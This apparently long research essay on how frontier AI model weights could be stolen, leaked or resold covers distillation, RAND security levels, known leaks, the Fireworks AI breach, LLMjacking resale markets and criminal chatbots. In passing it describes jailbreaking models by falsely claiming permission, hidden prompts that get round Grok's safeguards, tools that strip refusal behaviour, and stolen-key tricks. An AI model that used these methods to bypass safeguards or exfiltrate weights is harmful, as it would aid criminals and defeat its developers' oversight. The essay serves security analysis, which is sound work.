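
In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had set up at least 24,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 16 million exchanges, over 13 million of them by MiniMax. According to Just Security, when Anthropic closed accounts, others replaced them within hours. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, and Google described attempts to distill its Gemini models.

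DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and training it reportedly cost only about $6 million. At the time, the White House adviser David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. It is unclear whether a model's answers count as trade secrets under American law, which is one reason Just Security recommends sanctions over prosecution. It also acknowledges the objection that American laboratories trained their own models on material scraped from the internet.

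Nobody outside these companies knows how much they gain from distillation. Just Security, which supports sanctions, concedes that the gain is hard to measure from outside and says it probably depends on how well a company can use the answers. Dmitri Alperovitch, who in 2010 suggested a way to tell whether SpyEye's author really had the Zeus code, calls distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. Smuggled chips may be another reason, since an American official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on them.

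scaling01 looked for signs of it in the rate of progress. From about August to October 2025, scores for Chinese models began rising faster than American ones on one popular index. That could be distillation, but catching up may simply be easier than leading, and the index covers skills that companies can practise for. The timing can't settle the question.

For a company like Moonshot, distillation is a partial substitute for theft, since it copies some of a model's abilities and doesn't require breaking into a data centre. It is little use to a gang, because sixteen million answers help only someone who already has a good model and the computing power to train it further.

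Stolen weights would also make distillation much more effective. The thief could run as many queries as he could pay for, with no accounts for the company to close. He could also see the probability the model assigned to every possible next token, which is more useful for training a student model than the text alone. A state or company that could afford to run a stolen model could use it to train smaller ones that run on cheap hardware. These would be less capable, but they could spread among people who could not have used the original.

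### What the weights leave out

Citadel's makers could keep improving Zeus because they had its source code. Model weights are much less useful to someone who wants to build a better model. The number and size of the tables in a weights file show how the model's layers fit together, but the file doesn't show how the developer arrived at the numbers in those tables.

Even companies that publish weights tend not to disclose how they put together their training data. Moonshot describes K3's structure in detail, down to the number of experts, but NVIDIA lists the size of the model's training data and the methods of collecting it as undisclosed. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its data. A thief who took only the weights would also lack this information, along with the training code and the engineers' experience.

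He could also train the model further. Mistral spent three weeks on extra training before it released Large 4, and raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence. A common way of adjusting all of a model's parameters needs about 16 bytes of memory for each, or 45 terabytes for a model of K3's size. That would take about 160 B300s, which would cost roughly $875,000 for three weeks. Methods that adjust only a small part of a model are far cheaper.

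Further training can also remove a model's safeguards. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) calls the safeguards in open-weight models "easy-to-remove". How much removing them helps an attacker depends on how well they worked before. Uren describes a relatively unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, by telling the models he had permission. They objected ten times in more than 1,000 sessions. He did this without the models' weights, but the models' developers could have closed his accounts.

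In one respect, weights might be more useful than source code like that of Zeus to someone who wants to build a successor, because a frontier model can write software, including some of the code for training other models. scaling01 notes that K3 is among the best at writing the low-level programs that make AI experiments run faster. A stolen model could therefore supply a little of the expertise that the file lacks. The thief would still have to find the data and pay for the GPUs, so the people best placed to build on stolen weights are those who already train large models.

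## Control by a few firms: how weights are guarded and what has been taken

Slavik could give the Zeus source code to Panin because he worked under a pseudonym and had no employer or investors to stop him. The weights of a closed frontier model belong to a company, so nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI can retire and give the model to a competitor. Colleagues would find out, investors would sue, and the police would know whom to investigate. Frontier weights are therefore unlikely to start spreading through a private handover, as the Zeus code did.

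A company can still choose to publish a model, as Meta and Mistral have done. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists publication, theft by an outsider or an insider, and copying by the model itself as ways weights could end up on an outside server. The Zeus trojan couldn't have leaked its own source code, because the compiled program didn't contain it.

### The people and companies with access

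Slavik seems to have protected his private version of Zeus by giving almost nobody access to the code. An AI company can't do that, because its researchers experiment on the weights and its engineers load them onto the servers that handle customers' requests. Much of the hardware also belongs to other companies. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude partly in Amazon's and Google's data centres. Some of the people with access could leak the weights, and an intruder could get in by stealing their passwords.

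An insider can take valuable files for a long time before anyone notices. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with uploading more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology to a personal account over about a year. The files were documents, much smaller than a frontier model and easier to upload undetected.

Outsiders can also gain access through contractors. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report that outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected organisations. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they used the credentials of a member of an online forum who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Details from a data breach at another company, Mercor, helped them work out where to find the model. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond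 the contractor's environment. The outsiders could query the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access.

Companies also expose things by mistake. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* reports that a default setting in Anthropic's publishing system left nearly 3,000 internal documents open to anyone, including details of an unreleased model. A company wouldn't normally keep weights in a web publishing system, so this mistake is only weak evidence about how Anthropic guards them.

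Even paying customers can extract a small part of a model's weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used only ordinary queries to recover one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20. The method can't recover the other layers.

### Fewer places to guard, and a larger prize at each

Defenders benefit when few companies hold frontier models. Suppose 30 companies each hold one, and each has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year. The chance that at least one company loses its model that year is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. With three companies, the chance is about 6%.

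But if only three companies have the best models, attackers will focus on those three, and each company's risk will rise. With these made-up numbers, each company's risk would have to reach about 18% a year, nine times the original figure, before a loss at any of the three was as likely as a loss at any of the 30. Having fewer companies probably does reduce the danger from criminals, who can usually find an easier target. But a government may want one particular model and be willing to spend years getting it, so a ninefold rise in the risk from governments is quite believable.

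The calculation also treats the companies' losses as independent, but several companies could use the same cloud supplier or the same vulnerable software, so one flaw might expose more than one model.

A small number of companies is also easier to regulate. *Certified Safe* proposes requiring developers of the most capable models to get approval before they start training. A regulator could then check a company's security before the new model's weights exist.

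The size of the weights also helps defenders. A thief with a fast connection could copy a 1.6-terabyte model such as Kimi K3 within hours, but a company can slow the transfer. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights.

Ordinary answers need very little bandwidth. A server answering 32 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each and about four bytes per token, sends out 6.4 kilobytes a second. At that rate, sending 1.6 terabytes of weights would take nearly eight years, while sending the Zeus source code would take about seven minutes.

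A company with a thousand such servers sends out 1.6 terabytes of text every three days, so limiting its total traffic wouldn't be enough. It would have to limit each server's traffic. Even then, someone could walk out with a disk or steal a copy that the company had sent to a supplier.

### RAND's five levels

Much of the vocabulary for discussing weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, who wanted to give developers and policymakers common terms. They called the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. They sorted attackers into categories by the resources each could put into a single operation, then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop one more category.

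| Attackers | Rough size of the operation | Budget | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person for several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professionals | One person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people for several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading state agencies, in standard operations | 100 people for a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
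| The most capable state agencies, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people for years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

A budget of $1 billion isn't absurd for a government, given what training a comparable model would cost and that the attempt might fail.

The researchers also identified 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that these fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code, using stolen credentials, bribing or coercing staff, break-ins and tampering with hardware. The researchers estimated whether each kind of attacker could succeed with each vector. An attacker needs only one vector that works, so a company with excellent software security could still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

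RAND also recommended concentrating control of the weights within the company, by keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can read them.

These estimates rest largely on expert judgement from 2024, when attackers had much weaker AI. In July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, reported an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with public models. The company also used its own AI to detect and analyse the attack. Since RAND defined its attackers partly by how many people they had, a gang of ten with good AI agents may now belong a row lower in the table, and security that would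 have stopped crime syndicates in 2024 may not stop all of them now.

### What developers promise and how outsiders rate it

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of 12 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and identifies weight security as a common element. None of the 12 is a Chinese developer.

AI companies' promises to protect model weights usually depend on what a model can do. Anthropic committed to making theft by non-state attackers unlikely once its models reached a certain level of danger, and put that standard into effect in May 2025. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommended security levels from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest for models that could do AI research almost without human help. These recommendations are weaker than Anthropic's commitment, and companies can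 revise such policies themselves.

Outside estimates put actual security below SL5, the top of RAND's scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary written after Mythos appeared, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, enough to stop crime syndicates and insiders but not attackers with greater resources. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice falls short of SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first revision of a standard for reaching that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026, when people were still working out what it would require of a data centre that also has to be productive.

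Bengio and colleagues think developers could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would probably take years. They point out that private companies lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. Some developers had made no public security commitments.

A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't. RAND raises this problem in a later report on government policy, and it is a good reason not to rely on voluntary promises alone.

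The best-known public grades, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), are only a rough guide to weight security because they cover safety as a whole. The index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek and Mistral publish the weights of their main models, so there is little point in stealing them. xAI's failing grade is more worrying here because the company has kept frontier models closed, but it could guard its weights very well and still fail for other reasons.

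Outsiders mostly have to judge companies by what the companies publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that independent auditors use non-public information to check safety and security claims. Until such audits are routine, a rating of "roughly SL3" is an informed guess.

### Three early leaks

Outsiders have obtained weights that developers meant to restrict. The best-known cases date from 2022 to 2024, and each involved a different kind of transfer.

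**NovelAI**, a small company, launched a service for generating anime-style pictures at the start of October 2022. Within days, intruders broke into its code repositories, and the image model and much of the company's software appeared online as a torrent, a way of sharing files in which downloaders pass the parts they have on to others. NovelAI had built its model on Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that anyone could already run on a gaming computer. Hobbyists ran the stolen model in the same way and blended its weights into their own models.

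**Meta**'s language model LLaMA leaked without a break-in. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan. The source was presumably someone with approved access, or someone who had got the files from an approved person. Meta tried to have some copies removed, but people could already download the model without applying.

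LLaMA spread quickly in large part because it needed little hardware to run. At 4 bits per parameter, the smallest version takes up only 3.5 gigabytes, and by mid-March hobbyists were running it on laptops. Researchers at Stanford University also adapted it into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. But Meta had already been giving the weights to academics, so the leak does not account for every derivative. In July Meta released LLaMA's successor for general use, so the leak added only a few months of wider access.

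**Mistral** lost control of a model through a customer. In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. It was an old model that Mistral had made by further training Meta's Llama 2, and the leaked copy stored the weights at reduced precision. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a copy. This may discourage other customers from leaking models, but it doesn't prevent people from using a leaked copy.

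In both the LLaMA and Mistral cases, the developer had given the weights to outsiders before the leak. The companies with the best closed models have mostly avoided this by selling access to their models instead of copies, as Slavik did with his later customers.

None of the three models is known to have been resold before it leaked, as the Zeus source code was. The people responsible seem to have wanted others to have the models, and they gave them away at once. They could also expect many users, because hobbyists could afford to run all three. A leaked model of K3's size would have far fewer users, because few people can afford the GPUs.

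### The intrusions at Fireworks AI

Weights are also at risk when a developer or customer stores them with another company. Fireworks AI runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers and lets them train their own versions. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission.

David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, explains that the intruder read the settings of customers' model evaluation jobs, where customers had stored keys to other services. Fireworks first said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models or datasets. A month later, after an investigation by the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks said the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second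 Hack in Weeks* (2026).

The second intrusion came through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Hackers attacked the provider on 23 October. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that an intruder used the provider the next day to reach the machines and run an unauthorised job, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told reporters that this breach involved tens of thousands of files.

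Fireworks linked the early October attack to a financially motivated group engaged in LLMjacking, the theft of access to AI models for use or resale. The group was probably looking for keys to sell and may have come across the weights in the process.

The weights involved in these intrusions belonged to Fireworks' customers, and no frontier model was lost. Since the company specialises in open models, many of the weights were probably customised versions of models anyone could download. They were also incomplete, which might mean that training hadn't finished or that parts of the files were missing. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes them as unfinished. A half-trained model can still be useful, but a file with missing layers may be worthless. Fireworks' statement doesn't establish that the intruder copied every file he could reach.

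But the case shows how little a customer can do to protect weights held by someone else. A Fireworks customer depended on the company's security and, for anything on Fireworks' research machines, on the cloud provider's security too. Closed developers mostly use much larger suppliers, which presumably have better defences, but they depend on those suppliers' security in the same way. Reaching SL3 in its own offices does little to protect a developer's weights if a supplier with a complete copy is at SL2.

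One theft of credentials can also lead to another. The coding company Cursor traced an incident of its own to a key it had given Fireworks. According to David, that key gave access to stored records from coding agents, which contained more credentials. Someone used these to tamper with an extension for Claude Code, and Cursor served the altered version for about 11 hours on 29 October. The transport company Uber said an attacker had used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data, and that its alerts did not go off. None of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all these incidents.

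Fireworks responded by replacing credentials and moving some training jobs to a more isolated environment. It also suspended the feature that let customers upload and download their own datasets, which Yang describes as a temporary precaution. The company has not explained how the intruder got its internal credentials.

### What an empty record is worth

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented weight theft as of December 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the NovelAI case, unless they meant only leading models or had a strict standard for "confirmed". NovelAI acknowledged a break-in and the loss of software, and people could run the model in the torrent. For frontier models, the finding still seemed to hold in early December 2026. Fireworks was the closest publicly known case in the year since, and no leading developer had announced the loss of a closed model's weights.

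That record would look the same if there had been a theft that nobody disclosed. The victim may not know, as Fireworks apparently didn't for some time, and a company that does know has good commercial reasons to keep quiet. Data breach laws generally protect personal information, which is why Uber had to notify state attorneys general about the drivers' licences, but they don't usually cover weights. California's 2025 law on frontier AI does cover stolen weights, but requires the theft to be reported only if it leads to death or injury.

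If governments had stolen frontier weights five times, and each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, there would be a 59% chance that none had become public. The lack of known cases is therefore very weak evidence that states have not secretly stolen weights.

The lack of public reports is much better evidence about leaks than about thefts kept private. When LLaMA and Mistral's model appeared online, thousands of people noticed within days, and a freely available copy of a closed frontier model would attract far more attention. So it is unlikely that one has spread widely the way the Zeus code did. A small group could still be holding or selling a copy in private, as people did with the Zeus code for several months before May 2011.

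## What criminals sell now, and whether stolen weights would be resold

Criminals already sell a lot of AI, but mostly as access to models that somebody else runs. A gang that stole a frontier model would have to compete with these sellers, so their prices give some idea of what the weights would be worth to the gang.

### Stolen keys and the people who resell them

AI companies let customers' software use a model through an API, a connection between programs. The software sends an API key, a long secret string that identifies the account to bill, so anyone who copies the key can use the model at the account holder's expense. LLMjacking usually starts with the theft of such a key or of a whole cloud account. The security company Sysdig discovered the practice in 2024. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes thieves selling access to people whom AI companies had banned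 and to customers in sanctioned countries.

By 2026 the trade had become more specialised. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on cases that its incident-response business, Mandiant, handled during the year. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North and South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Several had never turned on the AI service themselves. David (2026) explains in *LLMjacking* that the thieves used stolen keys to switch on services such as Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Gemini API, and ran up the bill within minutes or hours.

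One group collected keys that programmers had left in public code. It tested each key by asking for a single token of output, a request so small that the victim's monitoring missed it. Another group set up a fake portal for AI users that asked visitors to paste in a login token, which let the thieves in without a password. A third attacker kept creating and deleting accounts to avoid usage limits. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that this attacker also watched the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim was being charged.

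In some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Duggan (2026), in *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking*, points out that Google doesn't give the number of incidents or victims, or the total loss, so these figures show how high the charges can get, but not what is typical. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, an article for the login-security company Okta, mentions a software architect with an unexpected bill for $25,000 and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports a loss of nearly $1 million. Some of these accounts may describe the same victim.

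Google found that one group of criminals often steals access to AI models and another group, which Google calls "LLM mixers", sells it. A mixer runs a gateway that pools many stolen keys, passes customers' questions to the real model, measures how much each customer uses and hides where the questions came from. In one investigation, Google saw two groups coordinating the theft and the resale, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*.

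The best-documented mixer is Jet Night, which advertised unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month. Duggan puts the legitimate equivalent at $100 to $250. In one incident, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, and Jet Night passed on nearly $1 million in costs to a single company. That sum equals a month's fees from about 16,000 subscribers. Nobody has published Jet Night's subscriber count, but if it was much lower than that, the victim lost far more than Jet Night earned.

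Sellers elsewhere offer even larger discounts. Kirk found access offered at 70% to 90% below the standard price. Ifeng's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, reports discounts of up to 97% and says some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company closes the customer's account.

Some sellers use free cloud credits instead of access stolen from customers. A service called Poison Claude collected the $100 credits that Amazon gives to new cloud users and used them to resell access to Anthropic's models. Hard evidence about this trade is rare, but a mistake in the service's set-up exposed a count of nearly 900 active users. Many buyers in this wider grey market aren't otherwise criminals. Unit 42 says that many are developers looking for cheap AI, and Kirk thinks it highly probable that some are people in China who can't get American models directly.

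Thieves get the access they sell from careless customers, and also by searching the internet for AI servers that their owners have left open. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in December 2025 and January 2026 in which cooperating criminals found such servers, checked them and sold access to them. Researchers' decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by October 2026, attackers had built an AI agent that took over exposed models by itself and used them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

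### Criminal chatbots

Other sellers advertise chatbots made for crime. WormGPT, the first famous one, appeared in the summer of 2023 and cost €60 to €100 a month. Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025) reports that the original WormGPT used GPT-J, an open-weight model.

WormGPT's creator soon closed it, but other people kept using the name. The security company Cato Networks examined two later versions. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reports that one simply passed questions to xAI's Grok, along with hidden instructions to get around Grok's safeguards. The other used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

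Xanthorox's seller described it as a custom AI that ran on private servers. Google investigated in early 2026 and found that it relied on several commercial AI products, including Google's own model, Gemini. Some of the customers' criminal plans had therefore been going to Google, which shut down the accounts it could identify.

Analysts from the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University examined the leaked source code of another of these services, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported (2026, *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети*). They found that the service ran on an open-weight Mistral model, which answered questions using publicly available articles about hacking. Hidden instructions told the model to act like an AI without restrictions. The advertisement promised automatic scanning of victims' networks and self-rewriting viruses, but neither feature existed. More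 than 4,000 people had registered, but only about 200 had paid.

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey of the market, similarly found that most of the products combine open-weight models, stolen accounts and thin layers over commercial services. Sellers drop a brand after a takedown or a failure and start again under another name. Rapid7 warns against dismissing all the products, because some do remove restrictions, and professional systems can cost thousands of dollars. At that price, buyers are paying for a reliable operator and connections to other criminal tools.

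None of these sellers is known to have trained a leading model. Criminals can get strong AI by stealing an API key or downloading an open-weight model, and both are much easier than stealing weights.

### How this trade resembles kit licences

Slavik sold his customers a builder but kept the source code, and Jet Night similarly sells answers without handing over the keys. Customers pay for use but never receive what they would need to compete with the seller, so the seller can charge them again.

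Today's sellers also offer customer support similar to what Citadel's buyers received. TrendAI's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* lists an advanced plan at $2,500 a year with early access to new features, direct contact with the developer and round-the-clock support. Citadel's developers supplied a new trojan when antivirus programs caught the old one, much as sellers now replace accounts that AI companies close.

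But Slavik owned what he was keeping back, while a mixer has only keys. The AI company keeps the weights and can cancel the keys at any time. Jet Night has had to post outage notices. Buyers could keep using a Zeus builder after its author left the market, but Jet Night subscribers lose access once the gateway closes.

Sellers of model access can also cheat buyers more easily than malware sellers could. Unit 42 warns that gateways sometimes send a customer's questions to an inferior model while charging for a better one. Someone who bought Zeus could check whether it captured a bank login, but it is much harder to tell from a few answers which model produced them. Herley and Florêncio expected bad goods to drive out good ones in this kind of market.

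A gang with stolen weights could avoid some of these problems, because no company could switch off its model and the gang could sell access for as long as there was demand. It is unclear whether this would be profitable.

### How many subscribers a reseller would need

Suppose a gang steals a model the size of Kimi K3 and sells access to it. The number of subscribers it needs is:

subscribers = monthly cost of computing ÷ monthly price

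Eight B300 GPUs, enough to run one copy, rent for about $63,000 a month. At Jet Night's price of $60, the gang needs 1,050 subscribers just to cover the rent. Poison Claude's 900 or so active users wouldn't be quite enough, even if they all paid $60. The 200 customers of the leaked Russian service would cover less than a fifth of the rent.

The server's capacity also limits how much each subscriber can use the model. If it handles 32 requests at once, about 33 subscribers would share each slot, and each could run requests for 22 hours a month. That would be enough for people who ask a few questions a day, but not for people who run AI agents all night. The attacker in the Jet Night incident made about 17 requests a second. If each took ten seconds to answer, roughly 174 would be running at any moment, which would require six of these servers. Renting them for a month would cost about $380,000,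 and the gang would need 6,300 subscribers to cover it.

These sums change greatly if someone else pays for the GPUs. According to Ifeng, some criminals and state-backed groups break into companies' cloud servers and run their own AI models there. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google also lists GPU rental among the ways thieves profit from hijacked accounts. The table compares a gang that pays for all its computing with one that steals nine-tenths of it.

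| Monthly price | Example of that price | Subscribers if the gang pays the full $63,000 | Subscribers if it pays a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | Jet Night | 1,050 | 105 |
| $200 | Top ChatGPT and Claude plans | 315 | 32 |
| $700 | Dearest "hacker AI" in Kommersant's report | 90 | 9 |

These figures leave out wages, advertising and the cost of finding new accounts to steal. Even so, a gang using stolen computing could make a profit with an ordinary number of customers.

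Stolen GPUs might also be easier to hide than stolen API access. Eight B300s cost about $2,100 a day, which a large company could overlook for a while. LLMjackers have run up bills nearly fifty times that large in a day. But the newest GPUs are scarce, and a sudden order for eight of them may attract attention. Whenever the victim shut down a server, the gang would have to load 1.6 terabytes of weights onto another, and it might leave a copy behind for investigators or the next intruder to find.

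A gang that controls a company's cloud account often doesn't need stolen weights, because it can switch on Claude or Gemini there. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, writes of the Jet Night case that criminals needn't steal the model if they can sell access to it while its real customer pays.

Stolen weights would therefore have to offer something that stolen keys don't. With the weights, the gang could remove the model's safeguards so that it answered any request, and no company could monitor them or close their accounts. Some criminals pay more for fewer restrictions. ReliaQuest, a security company, found a forum user selling AI accounts intended for vetted security teams. He started at $140 each and raised the price to $600, citing high demand. Another user said he had already paid someone $500 for one. These are only asking prices and boasts, but they suggest that a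 few buyers would pay well above $60 for a strong model that did what they asked.

### Would resale pay?

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would make much money, though he considers several other reasons for stealing them. The post is short, and he describes it as hastily written, but it sets out the main objections to the idea of a resale market.

The first is that a thief has no advantage in running the model. Even a state such as Russia has fewer GPUs than OpenAI and would serve fewer customers, so each answer would cost it more. Banerjee makes an exception for a model the company has not yet released, but he expects the company to respond by releasing its best model and undercutting the thief.

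This is a strong argument against a business that operates openly and pays its own costs. It is much weaker for criminals who steal their computing power, or for customers whom the AI companies won't serve at any price. A company also might not want to respond to a theft by releasing the model. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and if someone had stolen it then, general release would have given every other attacker access too.

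The objection still holds in a weaker form. Mixers can sell cheaply because the answers come from the AI company's own efficient, well-maintained servers. A gang running stolen weights on stolen GPUs would have to maintain a difficult system itself, so its service would probably be slower and less reliable than Jet Night's.

Banerjee's second objection is that open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind. Most of the estimates put the lag at four months to a year, and the study Kommersant describes puts it at 5 to 13 months for hacking tasks. A thief would have that long to sell stolen weights before people could download an equally capable model. He could make good money in six months but couldn't build a lasting business on one theft.

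Another obstacle to resale is the shortage of buyers. Banerjee thinks another government might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but assumes that only countries competing to build the most advanced AI would want them. Even those buyers would learn little about how to train the next model. He may be underestimating demand from criminals, who would pay far less but wouldn't care how the developer had trained the model. A few dozen gangs can be enough to form a market. The SpyEye malware, for example, had only about 150 known customers.

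Others think a black market in AI models is inevitable. They argue that criminals already trade in weapons, malware and stolen personal data, and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. They conclude that somebody will remove such a model's safeguards, adapt it for hacking or fraud, and sell it.

This argument is right that there would be plenty of altered open-weight models. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July the model-sharing site had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Some were advertised for cyberattacks. Such models can also be dangerous. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests.

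But anyone could download these models for free, which makes copies hard to sell. Sellers of criminal chatbots mostly charge for running a model as a convenient service. The trade in altered open-weight models therefore doesn't show that people would pay for copies of stolen weights. Stolen frontier weights would be scarce at first, so people might pay for them, but that scarcity would also give their holder a reason not to share them.

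Whether stolen weights would be resold depends more on who holds them than on any general tendency of files to spread. The three hypothetical cases below all involve a closed model about as large as Kimi K3.

### A state service that keeps the model secret

A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights and told nobody would have little trouble running them. Renting a hundred servers with eight B300s each would cost about $6.3 million a month, which a large agency could afford. The agency could then use the model for hacking without the developer seeing its requests.

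The agency might gain by giving a copy to the military or to a domestic AI company, which could train its own models on the stolen model's answers. It has much less to gain from selling copies. A foreign buyer might resell the file or fail to protect it, and publicity would harm diplomatic relations. Banerjee adds that the developer could train a model to react in a particular way to a secret phrase. If anyone offered the stolen model to the public, the developer could identify it by typing in the phrase. The developer would then tighten its security, making the next theft harder.

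Open-weight models would probably catch up with the stolen model in four months to a year, and the agency would then want a newer one. This makes secrecy easier, because the agency would have to keep the weights from leaking for a year at most, while Slavik kept GameOver Zeus from spreading for more than two and a half years. After that, an accidental leak would add little to what everyone could already download. A leak in the first few months would be much worse, just as the Shadow Brokers' release of EternalBlue was much worse for people who hadn't patched their computers.

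An unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, however, could still benefit a thief after it became outdated, because the thief would have used it to build a better one. Banerjee thinks a lagging country could use such a model to overtake its rivals.

This case resembles two parts of the Zeus story, the private handover to a chosen successor and the version that Slavik kept for his closest associates. No one resells the file openly, and ordinary criminals never see it unless it leaks.

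### An insider who posts the file for free

Suppose an employee posts the model as a torrent because they believe it should belong to everyone. Thousands of people might download the file, but most couldn't run it at a useful speed. Those who could would include rival developers, universities and companies with their own GPU servers, though many of these would presumably avoid stolen property. Grey-market resellers have fewer scruples, and the gateway software that Unit 42 describes already sends customers' questions to different models. Its operators could add the stolen model to their menus once they had somewhere to run it.

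The people passing the file on would have almost nothing to lose, since they wouldn't be trying to sell it. Hobbyists might also gain admirers by releasing a smaller version or one without safeguards. The AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request, and free tools now remove that part. A version that refuses less would probably appear soon after the leak.

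Nobody could charge much for the file itself. Sellers could still charge for running the model, but any of them could offer the same one, so competition would push the price towards the cost of the GPUs. Sellers using stolen computing power could undercut the rest. As in the state's case, the leaked model would lose its lead in four months to a year, but most of the harm could come earlier, from gangs that already had targets and computing power.

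If stolen weights were released for free without first being resold, the result would resemble the May 2011 leak of the Zeus source code, which came after months of resale. Derivatives would follow, as Ice IX and Citadel followed the Zeus leak, but fewer people could afford the GPU time to build them.

### A gang that sells copies through escrow

In May 2026, a gang called TeamPCP tried to sell five gigabytes of what it said was internal source code from the AI company Mistral, including code for training models. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* gives the price as no more than $25,000. Mistral confirmed a breach but said the hackers had not reached its core code or its research systems. The group promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to buy the files back and threatened to release them for free if nobody bought them within a week, according to Rankiteo's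 *Mistral AI*.

In September, somebody was again offering Mistral code for sale. Amir (2026) reports in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that Mistral denied a new breach and that the code looked much like the material from May. If it was the same code, somebody was still trying to sell files that TeamPCP had said would go to a single buyer or to everyone. There was no sign that the sale included weights, but it closely resembles the trade in Zeus.

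Suppose another gang steals a frontier model from a supplier, perhaps while looking for keys, as the intruder at Fireworks AI probably was. The gang would first have to convince buyers that the file is real. Letting them query the model remotely wouldn't prove much, because the seller could use a stolen key to relay their questions to the company's own servers. An LLM mixer could already commit this fraud. A careful buyer would want the file itself, and could rent eight B300s for a day, for about $2,100, to test it. Escrow would protect the buyer's payment during the test.

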